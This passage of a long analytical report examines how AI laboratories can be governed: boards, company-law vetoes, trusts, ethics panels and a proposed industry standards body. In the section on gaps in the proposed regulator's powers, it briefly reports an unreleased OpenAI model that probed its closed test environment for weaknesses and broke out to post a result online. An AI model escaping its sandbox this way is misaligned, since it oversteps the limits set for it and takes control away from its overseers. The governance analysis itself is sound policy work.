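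If Microsoft kept to these words, it would have to halt development, which goes further than promising not to release a system. The words also put the burden of proof in the right place. But almost any powerful system has some potential to run away, and no one can strictly prove that it won't, so much depends on who applies the test. Suleyman applies it at Microsoft, and he reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Bloomberg's interviewer noted that the policy might conflict with commercial pressures, and cited an observer who thought it could clash with Microsoft's need to justify its spending on AI.

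Suleyman's position is also easier to hold at Microsoft than it would be at Google:

- Microsoft mostly sells software to businesses, which want AI they can supervise. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* makes the point that uses where mistakes matter still need a human overseer. Caution of this kind is partly a selling point.
- Microsoft has another source of models. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that the company was free to pursue its own superintelligence and also to work closely with OpenAI. If he halted a model of his own, Microsoft might still have OpenAI's to sell. Google has no comparable substitute for Gemini.

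In the same Fortune interview, Suleyman spoke of building a team devoted to "the absolute frontier" of research. Wanting to lead the field is compatible with being ready to stop, but that readiness is easy to express until stopping would mean losing the lead.

The main objection to relying on insiders is that the owner can take away their influence without dismissing anybody. Managers can leave a person out of a meeting, split up a team or add a layer of approval. Insiders also have to protect their influence, and the easiest way is to keep quiet, because somebody who objects to every launch soon stops being invited to meetings. A sensible insider therefore saves objections for the cases that matter most, but outsiders cannot tell this person from one who has stopped objecting.

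Those who favor persuasion from inside can reply that some people are too valuable to ignore. Google could not easily replace Hassabis, who has a Nobel Prize and the loyalty of many researchers. But being hard to replace protects only a few people, and only while Google needs them. It does very little for an ordinary safety employee, who may be the first to see a worrying test result.

Insiders may also not know enough. Microsoft at first said it had no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel had broken its terms of service. It cut off some services to the Israeli defence ministry only after The Guardian reported that they might be supporting mass surveillance. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the reporting was very good and that Microsoft had acted as soon as it knew. If so, even well-meaning executives needed journalists to tell them how customers were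 using the company's services.

### Outsiders compel

Critics of company ethics bodies object that the company creates them, picks their members, decides what they see and can dissolve them. Meanwhile, the company can tell legislators that it is dealing with the problem. Critics call this "ethics washing" and regard the bodies as a substitute for regulation. If they are right, DeepMind's founders spent six years seeking a better form of self-governance when regulation was needed. A law would bind Google whether or not it trusted Hassabis, and would also bind OpenAI and Meta.

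Staff organisers share this distrust of voluntary bodies, but they want employees to do some of the compelling. Staff at Google DeepMind have tried to form a union for this purpose. Employees know things that an inspector may never find out, and a company can hardly train a model if enough of them stop work together. A single employee can do much less, though a public resignation sometimes gets a response. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development. Amodei may well have been working on the plan before Coxon left.

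Hassabis has joined those calling for outside control. On 14 July 2026, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body for the most advanced models. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, lives on the industry's money and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body would work like this:

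1. It would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passed the thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from.
2. Laboratories would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States.
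4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority of the board, more than the third of the seats that the founders had asked Google to accept.

Hassabis gave up on an independent board for one company but wants one for the whole industry, probably because of the race between laboratories. He told the Stanford audience that the laboratories were in a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. All of them might prefer to test for longer, but a laboratory that does so alone falls behind. An insider at Google can at best persuade Google. A rule covering every laboratory would remove the competitor's advantage. It would also make it easier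 for the insider to persuade Google to halt, because Google would lose much less if OpenAI had to stop as well.

The proposal also addresses some of his complaints about boards and rules. The body would update its tests about every three months, so nobody would have to guess years ahead where the limits should be. Like any board, the body could still fail at the decisive moment.

Suleyman and Nadella endorsed the idea, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis now broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release. Amodei wanted a tougher system, in which a government agency like the aviation regulator could block unsafe models. It is slightly worrying that companies are so pleased with a plan to regulate them. They may want to escape the race, or they may expect considerable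 influence over a regulator they pay for.

FINRA's history gives some support to the second explanation. Kahn describes complaints from Senator Elizabeth Warren that it serves the brokerage firms that fund it, and from a former head of enforcement that its fines are too low to change how large firms behave. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least thirteen firms that seemed to qualify. The analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's proposal "self-serving". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

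The proposed powers also have gaps. Until the tests became compulsory, the body could only advise, and Hassabis's 30 days are a maximum, though Kahn gives them as a minimum, which would be a much stronger commitment. Even with compulsory tests, the body could only block release in one country. It would have no power over training or use inside the company, which can also be dangerous. The same article by Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its closed test environment, then broke out to post a result online. OpenAI paused the model's use and developed new safeguards. A regulator that first saw the model 30 days before release would have learned of this too late to prevent it. The tests might not apply at all to a model that a government built for its own use.

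Legislatures are slow, and Hassabis said at Stanford that rules written two years earlier would already be "ancient history". But governments can act quickly with powers they already have. In June 2026 an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, Axios reported. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted. No ethics board or safety team at Google is known to have done anything comparable. However, the order came without rules or a procedure to ensure that the government would use this power wisely, or at all, the next time.

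A government can also lose interest. In September, Herrera writes, President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as exaggerated. Lab leaders had said earlier that, because of antitrust law, they would need the government's consent for a joint slowdown. On 15 September, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the standards body Hassabis had suggested, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that two weeks later the White House produced a safety pact with AI companies that left them to police themselves and carried no penalties. People who rely on Washington therefore depend on the goodwill of elected officials, whom large companies can lobby.

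Finally, outsiders can only stop what they know about. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic to check its safety practices and report incidents. This would help a great deal, if it happens. Suleyman supports disclosure to outside parties, but told Herrera that laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years without settling who would be neutral enough, what the work would involve or when it would begin. An evaluator who is there by invitation also has the insider's problem, since the company can end the invitation, and only a legal right of access would fix that.

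Outside control may still work despite these difficulties. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, specialists wrote in July that the success of outside control would depend on design choices that were still open. Some people in the industry are gloomier, and told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy might be impossible to reconcile with safety. If they are right, careful insiders and well-meaning owners will struggle to keep AI safe too, which strengthens the case for a regulator that can bind all the competitors at once.

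### What the disagreement turns on

People on different sides of this argument often agree about the danger. They disagree about four more practical questions, and evidence can help with all of them:

- Can anyone make a safety body's power irrevocable? The founders' plan for DeepMind depended on it. If the owner can always take the power back, then the 3-3-3 board would only have been a more formal way of persuading Alphabet, and Hassabis gave up less than it seems.
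- Do outside panels restrain a company? Brin and the critics of ethics washing are both doubtful, for nearly opposite reasons. He expected the outsiders to misuse the panel, while they expect the company to ignore it. A panel that changed an important decision against the company's wishes would be evidence against the critics.
- Do safety promises last once they become expensive? Anyone content to let the owner decide has to hope so, and so does anyone reassured by Suleyman's red lines. If companies drop their promises when the market changes, only a promise that somebody else can enforce is worth much.
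- Does influence inside the company last? Hassabis's later view needs it to survive both fierce competition and a change in his own job. If it doesn't, he and the other founders were right the first time to want something in writing.

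## Whether a safety body can hold a power its owner cannot take back

An owner can permanently give up power over its subsidiary, but it has to do so deliberately, because company law gives almost all of that power to the shareholders. DeepMind has one share and one shareholder, so its board is about as easy to overrule as a board can be.

### What a sole shareholder may do

Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets the shareholders of a British company remove a director by ordinary resolution (more than half of the votes), whatever the company has promised that director. If DeepMind had guaranteed a safety-minded director ten years on the board, its shareholders could still have removed that director early, though DeepMind might have owed compensation for breaking the promise.

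The removal procedure gives the director a little protection. LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?* puts the notice period at 28 days. The shareholders must also hold a meeting, because a written resolution cannot remove a director before their term ends, according to the Insolvency Service's *Decision making and meetings* (2011). The director may speak at the meeting and have a written statement sent to every shareholder beforehand. That statement might lead shareholders to oppose the removal in a company with thousands of them, but DeepMind's only shareholder is DeepMind Holdings, which would be the one proposing it.

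LegalVision says that no article or agreement can exclude section 168, but Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* notes an exception for directors who are also shareholders. The House of Lords accepted such an exception in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), where a company's rule tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove him. But a director needs at least one share to benefit from such a rule, and DeepMind Holdings owns the only one.

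The owner can also leave the directors in place and tell them what to do. Many British private companies use the default rules in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, which let shareholders direct the board to take or avoid a particular action. This requires a special resolution, which needs three-quarters of the votes, so a sole shareholder can always pass one. The same rules let the board take back any power it has delegated. If DeepMind's board gave a safety committee the final say over training runs, the board could withdraw that power at its next meeting.

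Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, while considering matters such as long-term consequences and the effect on the community. A director who honestly thought a model might cause a catastrophe could vote to stop it without breaching this duty, because a catastrophe would be bad for the shareholder too. But if the shareholder then appointed new directors who honestly disagreed about the risk, they could reverse the vote and also comply with section 172. Even if a director did breach the duty, normally only the company or its shareholders could sue.

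Suppose DeepMind's two directors refuse to let Google use a model, and that DeepMind's articles follow the default rulebook. DeepMind Holdings could reverse the refusal as follows:

1. It signs a written resolution appointing three more directors. Only removal requires a meeting, and the default rules set no maximum size for the board.
2. One of the new directors calls a board meeting. The notice need not be in writing, and the directors can join from anywhere.
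3. The board votes three to two to supply the model, and cancels any authority it had given to people who might object.
4. If DeepMind Holdings still wants to be rid of the two dissenters, it asks for a shareholders' meeting to remove them.

The first three steps might take a day. The fourth can take seven weeks, because the directors have 21 days to call the meeting and can set it for up to 28 days after sending the notice. If they do not call it, the *Companies Act 2006* lets the shareholder do so. The notice period can therefore delay a director's removal by a few weeks, but it does little to protect the director's decision. If the directors of DeepMind Holdings took DeepMind's side, the company above them could replace them in the same way, and so on up to Alphabet.

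### The rule in Delaware

American law is blunter. Anthropic and many other technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose highest court ruled in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988) that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must run it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. The directors owe no separate loyalty to the subsidiary's future.

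In August 1986 Panhandle, a gas pipeline company, decided to make its exploration subsidiary, Anadarko, independent on 1 October. On 30 September, with Anadarko's shares already trading in anticipation, five Anadarko directors met to consider contract changes that favoured Panhandle. Anadarko's general counsel warned that the terms were unfair to the people about to become its shareholders. The only director at the meeting with no ties to Panhandle voted against every change, and another joined him on most of them, but they lost those votes three to two. After the separation, a new board unanimously cancelled the contracts and went to court. The court recognised how one-sided the terms were but ruled against Anadarko, because until 1 October the old directors had owed their loyalty only to Panhandle.

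DeepMind is British, so a Delaware judgment would not bind it, but the case shows what can go wrong between an owner's promise of independence and the day it takes effect. Google could have set up a properly independent board for DeepMind and, the evening before it took over, had the old board sign a computing contract that let Google cut off DeepMind's chips at a week's notice. To prevent this, DeepMind's founders would have needed to settle the contracts before the separation and ensure that, by then, someone outside Google's control could refuse changes to them.

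### Devices that could entrench a veto

Alphabet could have used any of several legal devices to give a safety body a lasting veto. These devices differ in whose consent Alphabet would need to undo them, and in what it could still withhold while leaving them in place.

A company can protect some of its articles so that changing them takes more than the usual three-quarters vote. Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association* gives the example of a clause that cannot change without an outside party's consent. A safety body could hold that right of consent, but under section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006*, this protection never prevents a change that all the members agree to. Alphabet's British holding company, as the sole shareholder, could therefore delete the clause by itself. It might not need to, since Alphabet could also stop paying DeepMind and give the work to another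 subsidiary.

A special share, which lawyers often call a golden share, solves the first problem by making the safety body a member of the company. The share might carry no right to profits, but the company would need its holder's consent to change the articles, replace certain directors or resume a halted project. The British government holds such a share in Rolls-Royce to keep the company out of foreign control. If the safety body held one in DeepMind, Alphabet would need its agreement for any decision that requires the consent of every member.

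But the special share would have to be in the right company. Other Alphabet companies employ the staff and own the chips, so they could train the next model with the same people while Alphabet respected a veto held at DeepMind Technologies. A veto over Gemini would have to bind whichever companies own the model and run the data centres. Alphabet would be much more reluctant to grant that, because those companies also run its search engine.

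In a company limited by guarantee, the form that DeepMind's founders preferred, control depends on who the members are. If Alphabet were not a member, it would have no vote, and the directors' duty under section 172 would be to pursue the company's stated purpose. This would be a real transfer of control, but Alphabet could still withhold money, patents, code and trained models, or refuse to let its staff move.

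A trust can hold the right to elect directors without a financial interest in the company. This protects the choice of directors, which matters because a board's veto is only as reliable as its members. But trustees usually have to act through those directors, who may disagree with them or take too long. The trust also has no chips or money to replace what a supplier withdraws.

A licence can restrict the use of the technology itself. An independent DeepMind could have owned its models and licensed them to Google on condition that Google stop using any model the safety body ordered it to halt. If Google carried on, DeepMind could have asked a court for an injunction. Such a licence is nearly worthless between a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, because the parent controls both parties. It may be the best device available if the companies are separate, though Google would probably hold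 copies of the models on its own machines, and the court would act only after Google had disobeyed. Google could also stop paying for the licence or refuse to supply chips for anything new.

Control of money and chips matters less for a halt than for development, because a laboratory can stop work without a data centre. Alphabet's main advantage would be that it could continue without the laboratory, using its own copy of the model and staff willing to work on it. A safety body that wanted a reliable veto should therefore have cared most about control of the intellectual property. Alphabet could still threaten to cut funding for the laboratory's other research in response to each halt.

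### Five votes out of nine

DeepMind's proposed board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, and five of the nine votes would decide a question. If the DeepMind members wanted to halt a system and the Alphabet members wanted to continue, each side would need two of the independents, so the outcome would depend heavily on who was appointed.

Now suppose Alphabet could choose some of the independents, and that those members always voted with it. The table gives the chance that a vote to halt would pass if each remaining independent decides separately. In the first case, each has a 50 per cent chance of supporting the halt. In the second, the danger is fairly clear and each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it.

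| Independents chosen by Alphabet | Votes Alphabet can rely on | Other independents DeepMind needs | Chance of a halt, evenly balanced case | Chance of a halt, clear danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 of 3 | 50% | 90% |
| One | 4 | 2 of 2 | 25% | 64% |
| Two | 5 | Cannot win | 0% | 0% |

In the balanced case, one appointee friendly to Alphabet halves DeepMind's chances of winning the vote, and two settle it in Alphabet's favor. The exact percentages don't mean much, because real independents would talk to each other and an appointee might not vote as expected. Still, negotiating three independent seats would gain DeepMind almost nothing if Alphabet filled two of them.

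Each obvious way of choosing the independents has a cost:

- If both sides must agree on every name, either can leave a seat empty.
- If the independents choose their own successors, neither side can pack the board, but nobody can easily correct a bad choice.
- An outside institution could make the appointments, although it might know little about AI and would attract lobbying.

Short renewable terms would bring back the problem whichever method the founders chose, because members who want to stay have a reason to please whoever renews their terms.

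An empty seat could also lead to a tie. If the two remaining independents disagreed, the board would split four to four. The default British articles give the chair a casting vote in a tie, so the right to name the chair would be worth as much as another seat. If the chair had no casting vote, a tie would let the system run if the charter required a vote to stop it, but would block the system if the charter required a vote to approve it. The founders would have done well to ask for the approval requirement, because it puts the burden of persuasion on the people who want to go ahead.

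All of this assumes that the nine directors could keep their seats. If Alphabet had remained DeepMind's only shareholder, section 168 would have let it replace all nine, including the three representing DeepMind. Breaking a promise not to use that power might have led to a claim for damages, but the directors would still have been removed. A 3-3-3 board can hold a veto only if something takes the removal power away from Alphabet, such as a special share or a set of independent members.

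### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

Four other AI companies have tried some form of safety oversight, but only xAI, like DeepMind, belongs to a commercial parent. OpenAI had nearly the reverse arrangement in November 2023, when a nonprofit with a public mission controlled the business. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no vote on the nonprofit's board. When the directors dismissed Sam Altman, no shareholder could lawfully overrule them.

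OpenAI's directors still gave way within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. The directors could have kept their seats, but most of the staff would have left to rebuild their work at Microsoft. They negotiated instead, and most of them left the board.

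The OpenAI case is strong evidence that a legally secure board can lose in practice, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board ordered a halt on safety grounds. The directors had accused Altman of not being candid with them and gave little further explanation. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price. If the directors had published evidence that a particular model was dangerous, some of the staff might have backed them.

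When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors despite its minority stake. Its Safety and Security Committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can require the company to halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's powers a condition of allowing the restructuring.

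On paper this is much stronger than anything DeepMind has. The committee belongs to the body that chooses the company's directors, so the company cannot abolish it, and OpenAI would have to answer to two state governments if it broke the terms. But the Foundation and the company began with the same directors, except that Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board. If Kolter's committee stopped an important release, it would depend on support from people who were also responsible for the company's business. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped a release.

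OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft also tested a licence as a safeguard. For years Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it, so in theory the board could have cut Microsoft off from the most powerful systems. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and it gave up this power in the negotiation. Under the new agreement, Microsoft's rights to models ran until 2032 and covered those built after AGI, and an independent panel would check any claim that AGI had arrived. A laboratory that depends on one backer will often face similar pressure to give up a safeguard in exchange for something it needs.

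### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had also set up a joint deployment safety board to review powerful models before release. Neither company was the other's subsidiary, so the board's authority came from their agreement.

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. The tests took place in late 2022, months before GPT-4's public release. Microsoft at first denied that they had used the model, but later confirmed the account. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it found out.

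The tests were small and there is no sign that they did serious harm, but they are a bad precedent for a safety body that relies on a partner to bring models to it. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and its own users, so its engineers could start the tests without OpenAI's help. A right of approval would have been more effective if OpenAI had kept control of the model until the board voted. Google's product teams could presumably get a model from Google DeepMind at least as easily as Microsoft got one from OpenAI.

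### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which has no parent company, has gone furthest in using a trust. It is a public benefit corporation, a form of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect a number of directors that was to grow over time. That number is now four of the board's seven.

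The trustees have no financial stake and choose their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees in October 2026 as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees don't need to be able to evaluate a model, but they need to recognise which directors would listen to somebody who can.

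Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, which belongs to a company formed by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. This lets the founders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days. Amazon and Google own stakes without ordinary votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent.

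So no outside investor can replace the trust's directors the way DeepMind Holdings can replace DeepMind's. That is a considerable achievement, but a halt could still fail in several ways.

Anthropic's trust cannot order a halt itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To bring about a halt, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them. They do receive advance notice of some decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post.

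The trust's majority is also less secure than it appears. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats was still empty in early October after a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. If the trust's three had voted for a halt and the others against it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie. Zinner adds that the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, it could fill only three of the board's seven seats.

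An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that a large enough group of stockholders could change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Shortly before the share sale, loops found no such provision in the company's charter and assumed that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together. This protects the trust quite well against Amazon and Google. But a chief executive backed by the staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and at Anthropic the same combination could apparently overrule the trust lawfully.

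Anthropic's suppliers' contracts with it matter more than their shares in it. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic or decide when it can draw on promised funds. Zinner found no evidence that any of them had used these rights to pressure it. The share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, which would cover that year's commitments and leave about $46 billion. Anthropic could therefore afford a halt of some months if the people in charge wanted one. Mowshowitz doubts that they would, because he reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

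### xAI after the merger

The company closest to DeepMind's position is xAI, the laboratory behind the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it in February 2026, making it a true subsidiary of a parent that wanted its technology for a larger business.

Former employees told The Verge that month that safety work at xAI had almost stopped, and one said Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship. They may have had grievances, but the events of the previous weeks made their account easier to believe. Users had been making sexualised images of real people with Grok, and xAI restricted the feature only after several governments had opened investigations or blocked the service.

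The merger is not to blame for this, because Musk controlled xAI both before and after the sale, and the safety staff had no known veto for SpaceX to remove. xAI once had a weaker safeguard, its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation, which gave it a duty to consider the public as well as its investors. It began with that status in 2023 but had given it up by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. The company did not announce the change publicly, and nobody outside it had the right to stop the change.

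## Whether outside ethics panels restrain a company

Google and DeepMind have both sought advice from outsiders without giving them a veto over projects. DeepMind created the Independent Review Panel for its health work in 2016, and Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in March 2019. Neither group exists today. The health panel's record provides some evidence on whether outsiders would misuse a panel, as Brin feared, or the company would ignore it, as the critics feared. ATEAC is much better known, but it closed too early to provide evidence on either fear.

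### ATEAC

In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone images for the American military, and Google responded by publishing a set of AI principles. It then set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which, according to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), would consider some of the most complex questions that arose under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

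Kent Walker announced the council on 26 March at a conference in San Francisco. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019), he said it would review Google's projects and plans and write reports on whether any of them broke the principles. The council could not veto a project, but Walker thought its reports would "help keep us honest". Google promised less in its own post. The council would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Google did not commit to publishing the council's opinion of any particular project, or to replying to it.

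Google named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- De Kai, a machine translation researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
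- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- William Burns, a former American deputy secretary of state

Critics objected to two of the council's members on the first day. James had opposed gay and transgender rights, and the Heritage Foundation had spread misinformation about climate change. Gibbens was an odd choice so soon after Maven. Google (2019) wrote in the biographies released with the announcement that she had managed engineering for the Global Hawk, an Air Force surveillance drone, and that her company, Trumbull, worked in energy and defence. The council's subjects were to include military uses of AI (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*), so Gibbens might have advised Google on a market in which Trumbull did business.

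Acquisti announced on 30 March that he had declined the invitation. Business Insider reports that he did not think the council was the right forum for him to do this work. On 1 April a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published a letter asking Google to remove James. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) puts the number of employee signatories at 2,476. The organisers counted over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Either employee count is roughly one in forty of Alphabet's employees at the time.

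The letter was partly about how to choose a panel. It argued that the harms of AI fall mainly on groups that already face discrimination, so people from those groups should be at the centre of decisions about it. James (2019) described her role differently in *Agree with the left or be destroyed*, writing that she had accepted it to offer a conservative perspective and to test her thinking against members who might disagree with her.

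Floridi, another member, had not known who else would be on the council. He supported the campaign against James but stayed because he was not convinced he should resign before trying to do some good. Bryson, also a member, thought she could have argued with James in the meetings. She expected Google either to defend its choice or to correct it.

On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google dissolved the whole council, saying that ATEAC could not "function as we wanted" in the current environment. The employees had asked Google to remove one member. Bryson wrote on Twitter that the people who had called her naive were right.

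Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that the council's members had been going to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition. Google's staff told her they had chosen people who knew things the company did not, who would criticise it bluntly, and who would also listen and change their minds. These were sensible criteria for an advisory group. But Google had announced the names without explaining the criteria, so the public could only guess why a think tank president and a drone executive were among them.

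Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". A few months later, Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) described a process in which Google's own reviewers and executives decided which projects went ahead. Outsiders contributed through more than 100 workshops, conferences and similar events, but these were spread over the whole previous year, so many must have taken place before ATEAC closed. A guest at a workshop also has no continuing right to examine a company's projects. In 2021, Hassabis told his staff that a council would review DeepMind's research. Its members were mostly Google executives.

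ATEAC is poor evidence that Google ignores outside advice about safety. The panel was set up to advise Google, not DeepMind, and Google closed it over its membership before it had reviewed anything, so there were no findings to overrule. It is also poor evidence for Brin's view, because the members had no time to misuse their position. But it shows that Google could end a panel at any time without anyone else's approval.

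The episode is better evidence about the power of employees than about outside ethics panels. Employees got Google to abandon a public decision within three days, but Google lost almost nothing by closing an advisory council. The same number of signatures might achieve much less against a product that earns billions of dollars.

### The Independent Review Panel

DeepMind's health panel lasted more than two years and published two long reports, so it is a better test.

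In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. DeepMind wanted the records for testing Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. The company launched DeepMind Health in February 2016 and announced the review panel at the same time.

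The panel was announced two months before New Scientist's critical article about the Royal Free came out in April 2016. Some later articles, including one in Research Professional News, nevertheless describe the panel as a response to concerns about how DeepMind handled patient data. Huppert, the panel's chair, says in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that DeepMind had expected criticism because people would not want Google to hold even more information about them. According to Science Media Centre, DeepMind did not invite the panel's members until June, so the April article may still have influenced the choice of members.

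Suleyman chose the nine reviewers himself. They included Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. In the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), Suleyman wrote that he wanted angry and critical people "to yell at us". He admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing to let the reviewers speak freely.

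The reviewers had unusual freedom for people invited by a company:

- They could see almost anything at DeepMind Health except confidential patient data.
- They signed no confidentiality agreements and could talk to the press whenever they wished.
- They had £50,000 a year to spend on staff and outside experts, whom they chose without DeepMind's approval. In the first year they spent £59,315, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference.
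- They set their own agenda. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year, and had no say in what they wrote.

They could not order DeepMind to do anything. If it disliked a recommendation, their only recourse was to say so in public.

### What the reviewers found

For its 2017 report, the panel hired a security company to examine the Streams app, its code and the data centre. The company found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity, and the panel published the results in full. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar audit, and it replied that it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

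The reviewers also paid a law firm, Mills & Reeve, to examine the Royal Free data transfer. The firm concluded that DeepMind had not breached its contracts or patients' confidence, and that the hospital was responsible under data protection law because DeepMind had only processed the records on its behalf. This was consistent with a ruling by the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, a day before the panel's report appeared. She found that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act when it handed over the records.

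The panel did criticise DeepMind. It found the original agreement with the hospital unclear, although the two sides had already replaced it in November 2016, after criticism in the press. The lawyers thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data. Clinical experts warned that DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new system in a hospital. Another consultant noticed that staff could not use the touch screens while wearing surgical gloves.

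The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out twelve principles for health technology companies, then considered whether DeepMind Health could keep its promises if Alphabet told it to break them. The law would still bind DeepMind Health, but many of its promises went further than the law required, and the panel wondered whether a new chief executive or a decision by Alphabet could end all of those. The panel urged DeepMind Health to find ways of "entrenching its separation" from both Alphabet and the rest of DeepMind, so that its commitments would last.

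The reviewers had noticed an early sign of the problem in a breast screening project that was going to use Google's cloud computing, even though DeepMind's website repeated Suleyman's promise to keep patient data separate from Google accounts and services. They thought the cloud service was secure and did not accuse DeepMind of misusing the data, but they asked the company to explain what the promise meant.

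In DeepMind's reply of 15 June 2018, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the reviewers' challenges and said DeepMind would recruit a wider range of patients and clinicians to test its products, keep publishing its contracts with hospitals, and share its business plans once they were further along. King listed no measures to make it harder for Alphabet to overrule DeepMind Health.

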